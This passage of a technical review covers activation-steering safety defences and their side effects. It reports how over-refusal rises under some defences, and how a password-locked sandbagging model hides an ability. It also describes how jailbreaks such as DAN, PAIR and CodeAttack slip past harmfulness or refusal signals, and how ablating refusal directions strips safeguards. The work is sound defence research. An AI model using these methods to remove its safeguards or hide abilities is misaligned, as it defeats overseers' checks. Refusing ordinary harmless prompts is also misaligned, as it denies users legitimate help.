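The first row also complicates the forum dispute. With single-turn examples only, which is close to Zou and colleagues' original recipe, OR-Bench refusals rose from 8% to 14.3%. In the outside test of the released model, they rose from 4% to 38.5%. The two tests used different samples of prompts and may have counted refusals differently, and the training runs were not identical. Both tests showed more refusals of borderline prompts, but the size of the increase from the original recipe is therefore uncertain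 by a factor of several.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives rerouting far more text to act on. Lu and colleagues tested two small reasoning models, one Llama and one Qwen, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The table shows results for the Llama model. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

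| Defence | HarmBench compliance | ActorAttack success | OR-Bench refusals | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Circuit breaking | 52.8 | 77.5 | 3.7 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| X-Boundary | 13.3 | 34.0 | 7.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Circuit breaking hardly worked on this model. Its low rate of over-refusal is not a sign of success, since the model also complied with most harmful requests. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may represent text differently from ordinary chat models. The loss on AIME was one question out of 30. On the Qwen version, circuit breaking cut ActorAttack success from 79% to 54%, but it reduced compliance with direct requests from HarmBench by less than three points.

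X-Boundary protected both models better, with little apparent collateral damage. But its reported refusal rates for the two models match to two decimal places on all four over-refusal sets. This is very unlikely by chance and suggests a copying error, so at least one model's over-refusal results are unreliable.

Accuracy scores may also not reflect changes in how a model reasons. X-Boundary shortened the average AIME response from about 15,700 tokens to 13,300 on the Llama version, but lengthened it from about 11,000 to 13,000 on the Qwen version. Lu and colleagues warn that shorter outputs could indirectly hurt reasoning.

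### Agents and images

Zou and colleagues also tested rerouting on agents, which are models that take actions, usually by calling software functions such as one that sends an email. They added harmful and harmless function calls to the two training sets, rerouted Llama-3-8B again, and tested it on 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone about a fake lottery prize. Rerouting reduced compliance from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when they forced the model to begin its response with the name of the function.

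Circuit breakers slightly raised the score on a standard test of function calling, from 74.8% to 76.0%, while a written safety instruction lowered it to 72.0%. This is encouraging, but the test is a measure of ability, like MMLU, and checks whether a model makes ordinary calls correctly. Unlike OR-Bench, it doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. An agent that refused to delete a user's own files because deletion looked like sabotage could still score well on it. An unnecessary refusal may also disrupt an agent more than a chatbot, since it can stop a long task partway through.

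Results were similar for a model that accepts images. Circuit breakers reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 91.0% to 14.3% under an attack that subtly alters the picture. Scores on two tests of image understanding changed by half a point or less.

### Evaluations from 2026

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to protect ordinary behaviour at the output as well as in the activations. They retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B with an extra penalty on harmless text, the KL divergence between the trained model's token probabilities and the original model's. The penalty is meant to correct a weakness of the usual retain loss, which treats all changes to an activation alike, although some affect the next token much more than others.

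Simko and colleagues also tried to make the remaining failures less dangerous. Their honeypots are answers that look harmful to an automated judge but contain no usable instructions. Training penalises both honeypots and truly harmful answers, but it teaches the model to prefer honeypots if it fails. This could have made the model vague or misleading on harmless questions, but they found little sign of that. Adding honeypots lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 points on standard tests. TruthfulQA scores mostly improved a little, except on the version with free-form answers for Qwen-3 with circuit breakers.

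These tests don't measure refusals of borderline prompts, where earlier circuit breakers did most of their damage. TruthfulQA scores can also rise because a model has become more cautious, as they did when operators added a refusal direction to Llama-2.

Circuit breakers reduce accuracy only slightly, but how much protection they give in return depends heavily on the model. Simko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to find prompts that defeat each defence. Averaged over four judges, its success rate against Llama-3 fell from 84.9% without protection to 47.4% with circuit breakers alone. Against Qwen-3, it fell only from 77.3% to 72.8%. Adding honeypots lowered the Qwen-3 rate further, to 55.1%, but raised the Llama-3 rate to 54.6%.

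*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applies rerouting to a model trained to sandbag, or hide an ability on purpose, which gives a cleaner test of the method's precision. The model answers questions well only when the prompt contains a password. Rerouting its activations on prompts without the password made the hidden ability harder to recover. An edit to the activations that restored 99% of the lost performance before rerouting restored none of it afterward, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

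With the password present, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the adapter restored the plain password lock, so rerouting had blocked the ability without erasing it. Rerouting can therefore disable an ability in one context and leave it almost intact in another. But training had a clear boundary to learn here, because a password is either in the prompt or not, while no such marker separates harmful questions about meth from harmless ones.

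## Why suppressing one feature disturbs others

Three things could explain the side effects of editing, clamping and rerouting. The model may represent harmful and benign features along overlapping directions, so editing one changes the other. The edit may be so large that it outweighs the rest of the activation. Or the operator may have chosen an impure target, such as a direction that mixes several concepts.

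Each explanation predicts a different pattern of damage. If directions overlap, an edit should mainly hurt subjects close to its target. If the push is too large, it should hurt everything regardless of its direction, and the damage should fade at lower strengths. If the target is impure, the damage should shrink when the operator switches to a cleaner direction that controls the same behaviour.

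### Superposition and chance overlap

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues studied how a network might cope in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their small network squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

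$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. As *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, these directions can all be perpendicular if the network represents no more features than $h$ has dimensions. If it represents more features, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

Suppose the network fits three features into two dimensions by spacing their directions 120° apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When only the first feature is active, at value 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so all three features are recovered exactly. When the first two features are both active at value 1, their readouts are each 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well as long as overlapping features are rarely active at the same time.

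This overlap also makes the features vulnerable to edits. If an operator ablates the first feature's direction, the second feature loses a quarter of its strength, even when the first feature is inactive. The table of all the overlaps, $W^{\top}W$, is called the interference matrix. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how the entries for pairs of different features grow as the network packs more features into the same space.

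Real models have far more than two dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016. Ablating one direction would then remove $1/4096$ of a random benign feature's strength, or 0.02%, compared with 9% in the knife example. Even the closest of a million random features would have a cosine of only about 0.08 and lose 0.6%.

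Chance overlap is thus far too small to explain large losses under ablation. It matters slightly more when an operator adds a vector, because the resulting shift is proportional to the cosine, while the loss under ablation is proportional to its square. Adding a vector of length 12 would shift a typical random feature by 0.19 units, which may well have little effect on later layers. These estimates assume that features spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. If they mostly occupied 100 dimensions, a typical cosine would be 0.1, and ablation would still weaken a typical feature by only 1%.

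Shared directions can cause serious damage only if related features overlap more than they would by chance. That is plausible, since a question about how a poison works and a request to use it call for much of the same chemistry. Lu and colleagues also plotted activations for harmful and borderline-safe questions and found them partly mixed, which supports this idea. Such overlap is therefore a good hypothesis for damage to borderline subjects, but a poor one for damage to marketing questions or school mathematics.

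*Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that superposition probably carries over to real networks, but calls its results on the geometry of features "much more uncertain". Predicting which features overlap would require those results.

### When the push is too large

An added vector can disturb features that don't overlap with it at all. Before each attention or feed-forward part reads the residual stream, the model rescales the activation to a standard length, apart from some learned adjustments. Suppose that an activation has length 10 and an operator adds a perpendicular vector of length 10. The new length is

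$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1$$

Rescaling then multiplies everything by 10/14.1, so every original component falls to 71% of its usual size. The part of the model that reads the activation receives a weaker signal about grammar, arithmetic and the subject of the question, and a very strong signal for the added concept.

More generally, if the push is $\rho$ times as long as the activation and perpendicular to it, the original components shrink to $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ of their size. The shrinkage is slight for weak pushes but grows quickly, leaving 97% of the original size when $\rho$ is 0.25, 89% at 0.5, 71% at 1 and 45% at 2.

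Ablation cannot cause this kind of damage because it never lengthens an activation. Removing 3 units from an activation of length 10 leaves a length of about 9.5, and rescaling then makes the other components about 5% larger. This could be one reason ablation barely lowers MMLU scores while strong clamps lower them severely.

The best evidence that an oversized push causes the damage is O'Brien and colleagues' control, in which clamping a philosophy feature reduced Phi-3 Mini's accuracy at least as much as clamping refusal did. Accuracy also fell in all 57 MMLU subjects, which fits a general disturbance better than an overlap with harm-related concepts. But these results don't show that rescaling caused the damage, because a large push could also activate later features that would otherwise stay inactive.

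Rescaling alone doesn't obviously explain the sudden collapse of Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score either. Raising its clamp from 2.5 to 3.0 makes the push 20% longer where the feature is inactive. If the push at 2.5 was as long as the activation, rescaling would shrink the other components to 71% of their usual size at 2.5 and 64% at 3.0, a modest difference.

One possible explanation is that small errors compound over a long solution. In a hypothetical solution that needs 50 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly 61% of the time, but at 95% per step it finishes correctly only 8% of the time. This would also explain why MMLU scores fell much less over the same range, since the model only has to pick a letter. Nobody seems to have tested this idea on steered models.

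The *Neuron Persona Library* demonstrates this more directly. The website documents pushes along 442,368 directions in Qwen3-8B, each belonging to one neuron, a single unit in a feed-forward part of the model. The project pushed each neuron's direction up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" It started with a push 1.25 times as long as the typical activation and, whenever the reply was incoherent, tried weaker ones, down to 0.5 times.

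The model produced about 1.89 million replies for 884,736 combinations of neuron and direction. Each combination had at most three retries, so at least 38% of them must have given an incoherent reply at full strength. Of the replies kept, 34,220 contained a claim to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Most of the neurons involved presumably have nothing to do with identity.

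These figures support the view that a big enough push disrupts a model in many directions. They are rough, since the project used a single question and a language model as the judge, and no human checked the labels. They also don't separate the effect of the push's length from the effect of the neuron's meaning. Comparing them with pushes of the same length along random directions would separate the two better.

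### Harmfulness and refusal

Suppressing the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts probably targets more than one feature. A chat model normally refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so the difference captures both the model's recognition of harm and its plan to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

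*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* draws on steering as well as geometry. It reports that steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's interpretation of the request. According to an online summary of the paper, a model can also represent an instruction as harmless internally and still refuse it. So at least some over-refusal does not come from misclassifying the request as harmful.

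A simple example shows the effect of ablating a direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal. Suppose the harmfulness and refusal directions are perpendicular, and harmful prompts average 4 units more than harmless ones along harmfulness and 3 units more along refusal. The difference in means then has length 5, with a cosine of 0.8 with harmfulness and 0.6 with refusal. Ablating it removes 64% of a pure harmfulness signal and 36% of a pure refusal signal, even if the operator thinks of it as "the refusal direction".

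How much this happens in practice depends on where the operator measures. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from a later token that the chat format inserts before the answer. For each direction, they compared 300 harmful prompts with 300 harmless ones.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the refusal and harmfulness directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Chua and colleagues found the same overall structure in five model families. Because of the similarity around layer 12, an edit to refusal there would also change harmfulness. Operators can't just move every edit to layer 27, because an edit that late has few layers left in which to affect the answer.

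Jailbreaks exploit the separation between harmfulness and refusal. At layer 27, prompts using DAN, a jailbreak that gives the model a persona, still activated harmfulness but suppressed refusal. Successful PAIR prompts suppressed harmfulness but still activated refusal. CodeAttack, which hides a request in computer code, suppressed both and looked much like a harmless prompt. A defence triggered by the harmfulness direction at this layer would miss PAIR and CodeAttack.

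The harmfulness signal can return once the model begins to write. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and used them to compute a second pair of directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Along both directions, answers to DAN and PAIR prompts clustered with ordinary harmful answers, though too late to stop the model. Answers to CodeAttack prompts moved away from harmless answers but showed a weaker signal.

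These findings are good evidence that "harmful" and "refuse" are different targets, but their link to collateral damage is less direct. The geometry implies that steering with a direction that mixes the two will disturb both. However, Chua and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy an operator would preserve, or how much over-refusal they would avoid, by steering with one instead of the other.

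### What HARC's results add

Chua and colleagues used the two directions to build a defence, HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. It trains low-rank adapters so that harmful prompts activate both directions and harmless prompts activate neither. Write $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions. On a harmful prompt, the loss is

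$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the target value. With a target of 0.5, a prompt scoring 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0.4, all of it from refusal. On a harmless prompt, any positive cosine adds to the loss. HARC applies the same rule to the opening of the answer.

If a narrow, well-chosen target reduces side effects, HARC should do less damage than broader methods. In the table, attack success is the average percentage across four jailbreaks, and ability is the average percentage across five tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.

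| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | XSTest refusals | Ability | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | XSTest refusals | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7 | 23.9 | 64.7 | 25.7 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| Circuit breaking | 12.0 | 11.3 | 66.6 | 50.9 | 5.7 | 70.1 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 55.1 | 1.9 | 100.0 | 46.2 |
| CAST | 35.5 | 28.3 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 12.6 | 69.8 |
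| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 67.0 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 71.7 |

RepBend trains the model to shift its activations along learned safety directions, while CAST adds a refusal vector for selected prompts as the model runs. RepBend's broad change made Qwen refuse every safe XSTest prompt and lowered its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 53.6% to 0.4%. Qwen's MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points.

HARC's impressive figures don't prove that the narrow target was responsible. Training also penalised changes to the model's output on harmless prompts, and Chua and colleagues gave that penalty the most weight. The fine-tuned baseline lacked both the penalty and the coupling, so the comparison can't show which one preserved ordinary behaviour. XSTest is also a fairly easy test of over-refusal. On CoCoNot, another over-refusal test, refusals rose from 7.4% to 8.1% on Llama and fell from 9.4% to 4.2%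 on Qwen.

HARC is also easier to undo because it is narrow. An attacker who can retrain the model could break the defence with about 160 harmful examples. The coupling also deliberately brings the refusal and harmfulness directions closer together in the trained layers. By the cosine rule, ablating refusal in those layers later to reduce false alarms would probably disturb harmfulness more than it would have before HARC.

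### Several refusal directions, some better than others

A cleaner target could also exist within refusal itself. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for one by training the direction instead of averaging activations. Their method starts from a random vector and adjusts it to meet three goals:

- Adding it makes the model refuse harmless prompts.
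- Ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones.
- Ablating it leaves answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

In a comparison across seven models, ablating either the trained direction or the difference-in-means direction from the same layer lowered the TruthfulQA score, but ablating the trained direction lowered it less every time.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | Trained direction |
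|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The trained direction avoided 40% of the loss on average, from 10% on Qwen 2.5 3B to 61% on Qwen 2.5 14B, and removed refusal about as well. This is the clearest support for the impure-target explanation, because the model, layer and type of edit stayed the same and only the direction changed.

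Some of the remaining 60% may be unavoidable, since TruthfulQA rewards caution and an ablated model is less cautious. These experiments also delete refusal, as an attacker would, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how much damage a defender would avoid. The XSTest result is more relevant to a defender. On that test, the trained direction produced more refusals of harmful prompts at any given level of over-refusal.

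Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions of activation space that control refusal. They found cones, each containing all combinations of several perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. For example, if $b_1$ and $b_2$ are two of these directions, $2b_1 + b_2$ also controls refusal. A cone therefore contains infinitely many directions that meet the definition of a refusal direction, and the one a paper reports depends partly on the method used to find it. An operator can look for the direction with the mildest side effects, though lengthening any of them too far makes the model's output degenerate.

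### Perpendicular directions can still interact

By the cosine rule, ablating one direction leaves a perpendicular feature unchanged at that layer, but Wollschläger and colleagues show that the ablation can still change the feature at later layers. Suppose an activation has 4 units along $a$ and 2 along a perpendicular direction $b$, and the next layer adds half of the $a$ component to $b$. Normally the $b$ component rises to 4. If $a$ is ablated first, the $b$ component stays at 2, half its normal value.

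They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that an edit to one direction leave the other unaffected throughout the model. Several refusal directions passed this test too, which suggests that models have more than one mechanism for refusing.

Harmfulness and refusal are unlikely to be independent in this sense, because whether the model refuses depends partly on whether it detects harm. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces how detecting sensitive content leads to refusal in three small models. In Qwen3-8B, the detection signal formed at layers 15 and 16. A component at layer 17 then helped start a signal towards refusal, which later components strengthened. Weakening detection at layer 15 can therefore weaken refusal in later layers, whatever the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

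Fourth, interaction between layers can cause collateral damage even when the target is pure and the push is small. It also limits what an operator can learn from measuring angles at a single layer.

### Old features with new jobs

Models learn most of what they know before safety training teaches them to refuse. If that training builds refusal out of existing features, suppressing refusal could disturb whatever else those features do. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for this reuse.

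When sparse autoencoders trained on six base models (models without the later chat training) were applied to the chat versions, reconstruction was only 7% to 9% worse. On tokens where a base model and its chat version had clearly different activations, their active features overlapped by only 10% to 50%. The base model's features still described the chat model, but chat training had changed when they were active.

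Galichin and colleagues then studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They combined the 64 features most specific to harmful prompts in the chat model to approximate the usual refusal direction. The best approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with that direction. Even so, ablating it cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as ablating the usual direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless prompts.

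Choosing features by their activity in the base model worked much worse. The share of safe responses fell only to about 70%, and adding the direction almost never caused a refusal. The two sets of 64 features shared only 5. Chat training therefore seems to have made harmful prompts activate existing features that they had not activated much before.

The low cosine may be the most interesting result for collateral damage. The reconstruction leaves out 74% of the squared length of the difference in means, yet ablating it worked equally well. Much of the usual direction may therefore be unnecessary for removing refusal, which would make it an impure target. Some of the missing part clearly matters, though, since the reconstruction was only moderately good at causing refusals.

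Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also find that fine-tuning reuses what neurons learned to do in pretraining, so reuse looks well supported. But the claim that suppressing a reused feature damages its original function is a hypothesis. Galichin and colleagues tested whether the features control refusal, but they didn't test what else the model lost without them.

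### Neurons may be cleaner than expected

The impure-target explanation would be less worrying if models contained clean units that an operator could edit. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, which they attributed to superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence.

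In an essay, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs were extensions of one idea. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

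A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or clearly dominant role, though some mix concepts. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so relatively few neurons seem to matter at any moment. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

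That sparsity varies with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models against the same 2.9% limit. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, but the largest has about twenty times as many neurons. An operator working on a large model would therefore have many more units to understand for each token.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron that adds only one concept at a time can still serve unrelated purposes. One in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to hinder password cracking could also affect answers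 about the Bible.

Features can overlap in the residual stream, where most safety edits act, even if each MLP neuron represents only one feature. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not among the neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons writing to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 108 neurons per dimension, so their outputs couldn't all be perpendicular even if each neuron had only one function.

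The new evidence therefore weakens the claim that a model's neurons are hopelessly mixed. We can infer little from it about the purity of a difference in means, which adds together the output of many neurons. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. This makes neurons a plausible alternative target, but it doesn't show that targeting them causes fewer side effects.

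### Clear features with scattered effects

Even a feature with a clear meaning may not have a predictable effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the effects on the model's scores for possible next tokens. They used three sparse autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. Removing a feature subtracts some multiple of its decoder direction, so the edit always points the same way.

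Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in these scores in context $i$. Across $n$ contexts, the average agreement is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

An agreement value near 1 means that removing the feature has the same kind of effect everywhere. But the value can be low even when the feature does the same job in every context. For example, removing a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt might lower the score for "apple" in one context and for "car" in another. These changes are perpendicular, so their agreement is zero.

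Hoang and colleagues collected features that were active in nearly all examples of copying, rule-following and translation tasks. On a task that required the model to find the right label for a set of words, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

Yet only three of the 239 selected features consistently pushed the output in one direction. Another three had effects confined to a few directions, and 74 had diffuse effects. The remaining 159 fitted none of these categories, and Hoang and colleagues warn against treating them as diffuse too.

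Features tied to facts were somewhat more likely to have effects confined to a few directions. The study tested features that help change which country a model associates with a city. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data fit this pattern. Only 25 out of 10,632 had a single reliable direction. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from how the study selected them, because features in the first group had to be active almost all the time and those in the second had to control a particular fact.

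The scattered effects could arise because later layers turn the same edit into different changes, or because the features are impure. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. An overly large edit is a less likely cause, since removing a feature subtracts only what was there.

Hoang and colleagues tested one small model at one layer, with at most 64 contexts per feature, and none of their tasks involved harmful requests. A refusal feature might behave more consistently than a copying feature, because refusals tend to begin with the same few words. A feature for dangerous chemistry would have to help produce different words in every answer, so the effects of removing it could be much less predictable.

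## Measuring and predicting changes in other behaviours

Even a clear feature can have scattered effects, so an operator can't work out an edit's side effects from the feature's name. The operator can instead steer the model and measure many other behaviours, or try to predict the side effects before steering. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, takes the first approach with fixed tests. Two studies from 2026 attempt prediction, one for steering directions and one for SAE features.

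### Effectiveness and entanglement

*SteeringSafety* covers 18 datasets and three main models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In three sets of experiments, Siu and colleagues steered each model to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or remove refusal. They split hallucination into contradicting a supplied text and making up facts, and bias into stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions and agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups.

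The five steering methods differ in how they find a direction and how they apply it. DIM ablates the difference in means, and ACE does the same with the affine correction. CAA adds a difference in means computed from multiple-choice prompts. PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most. LAT pairs activations at random, takes the difference within each pair, and adds the direction along which those differences vary most.

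The effectiveness score measures how much of the possible improvement the steering achieved. With $y_b$ for the original score on a target dataset $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y'_b$ for the score after steering, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \frac{y'_b - y_b}{1 - y_b}$$

where $B$ is the set of target datasets. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 counts as 25%, because it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

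The entanglement score measures how far everything else moved. It is the root mean square of the changes on all the datasets $D$ outside the target:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Suppose steering changes four other scores by +2, −6, 0 and +3 points. The squares are 4, 36, 0 and 9, which average 12.25, so the entanglement is the square root of 12.25, or 3.5 points. The plain average of the changes is −0.25, which would make the edit look almost harmless.

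Squaring also discards the sign, so an edit that improved every other behaviour would get a bad entanglement score. Siu and colleagues therefore calculate the share of the squared total that comes from changes for the worse. If higher is better on all four datasets in the example, this share is 36 out of 49, or 73%.

In Goyal and Daumé's terms, the score combines general and control specificity. It doesn't cover robust specificity, because none of the datasets consists of jailbreaks.

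### Results for hallucination and bias

The table shows how much steering against hallucination or bias changed other behaviours, averaged over methods and models. Each entry gives the entanglement score in percentage points, followed by the harmful share in brackets.

| Behaviour affected | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
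| Social behaviour | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Factual misconceptions and distorted rewriting | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Bias | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Hallucination | target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |

Social behaviour here means flattering the user, favouring the developer's own brand, claiming human traits, and trying to keep the user talking. The table leaves out political opinions because neither direction of change counts as harmful.

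Moral judgement and social behaviour changed most, while reasoning changed by no more than 2 points. But part of the difference between social behaviour and reasoning may be noise, because each test of social behaviour has only about 110 prompts. If an edit flipped 10% of the answers at random, with each flip equally likely to be for better or worse, the expected entanglement score would be about 3 points on a test of that size and about 1.4 on a reasoning test with 500 questions. Such noise can't explain the result for moral judgement, which comes from 750 questions.

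Across all the experiments, 84% of the squared drift was harmful. Removing refusal had by far the largest side effects and accounted for about 72% of the total squared drift, so the 84% figure mostly reflects this attack. The published scores imply a harmful share of about 80% for steering against hallucination and 75% for steering against bias. Of the 858 nonzero changes, 515 (60%) were harmful, so the harmful share of squared drift is higher partly because the harmful changes were larger.

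Side effects differ greatly between combinations, which the averages don't show. Two methods aimed at the same behaviour in the same model can have opposite side effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, both PCA and CAA reduced made-up facts, but PCA also reduced contradictions of the supplied text while CAA increased them. In an additional experiment, Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better moral judgement. With CAA and ACE, the model contradicted supplied text less often but made up more facts and became more biased on both measures.

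The effectiveness of steering against bias stayed below 20%, probably because the unsteered models already did well on these tests. Siu and colleagues compare methods by the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which is easy to misread when effectiveness is this low. LAT scored 8.4 for bias on Qwen-2.5-7B, much higher than any method scored for hallucination, even though it reduced bias only slightly.

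Siu and colleagues also tested Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and concluded that the ranking of methods is stable across sizes. LAT did have the best ratio for bias at all three sizes, but the ranking wasn't stable for every method. DIM's ratio for bias rose from −2.75 on the smallest model to 0.54 on the middle one and 6.88 on the largest, so a developer who tested DIM only on a small model would have rejected it.

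### The KL filter and conditional gating

The interventions behind these results had already passed a screen for side effects. For each candidate layer and strength, Siu and colleagues gave the edited and unedited models prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and compared their probabilities for the first token of the answer. They discarded candidates with an average KL divergence above 0.1, then chose the remaining one that worked best against the target.

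A limit of 0.1 still permits noticeable changes. Suppose a model has a 2% probability of opening its answers with "Sorry", and an edit's only effect is to raise that probability. The edit would pass the filter if it raised the probability to 10%, but not if it raised it to 20%.

Without the filter, steering against hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter changed the layer or strength chosen by Siu and colleagues' procedure in 12 of 30 cases for hallucination, but in only 2 of the 30 combinations of bias type, method and model.

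Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which used a gate instead of the filter. For hallucination, gating was usually the most effective of the three settings and caused only slightly more entanglement than filtering. Gating still had side effects, including Llama-3.1-8B's partial loss of its safeguards.

Gating did worse for bias. Siu and colleagues explain this by saying that bias prompts resemble the Alpaca prompts used to calibrate the gate, so it opens too often. Their calibration results fit this explanation poorly. They measured each gate with an F1 score, which is 1 when the gate opens for every target prompt and no others. On Llama, the gates scored at least 0.96 for stereotype questions, compared with 0.71 to 0.94 for made-up facts, where gating worked better. Another possible explanation is that the stereotype test is multiple-choice, and the gate opens for other multiple-choice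 tests too.

### Why reasoning looks robust

Reasoning barely changed in *SteeringSafety*, but Phi-3 Mini's accuracy fell badly when O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature. The KL filter probably explains some of the difference. The strongest clamp made the model refuse most safe prompts, and the filter would almost certainly have rejected an edit that changed the openings of ordinary answers so much.

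But the filter can't be the whole explanation, because it hardly affected which bias edits Siu and colleagues selected, and reasoning was just as stable with those edits. The type of edit probably matters too. DIM and ACE use ablation, and the other three methods add a vector with a strength of at most 3, so excessively large edits are less likely.

The tests were also unlikely to reveal damage to a model's ability to solve problems step by step. *SteeringSafety* measures reasoning with multiple-choice science questions, which the model had to answer with a single token. When O'Brien and colleagues applied their strongest clamp to Llama-3.1-8B, its score collapsed on GSM8K, which requires worked solutions, but fell far less on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. A similar collapse could have occurred in Siu and colleagues' experiments without affecting their reasoning scores.

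An additional test used documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and no score changed by more than 6.1 points. However, the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B answered only 26% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so its score could hardly fall. The benchmark therefore shows that mild edits leave short multiple-choice answers intact, but it provides little evidence about longer reasoning.

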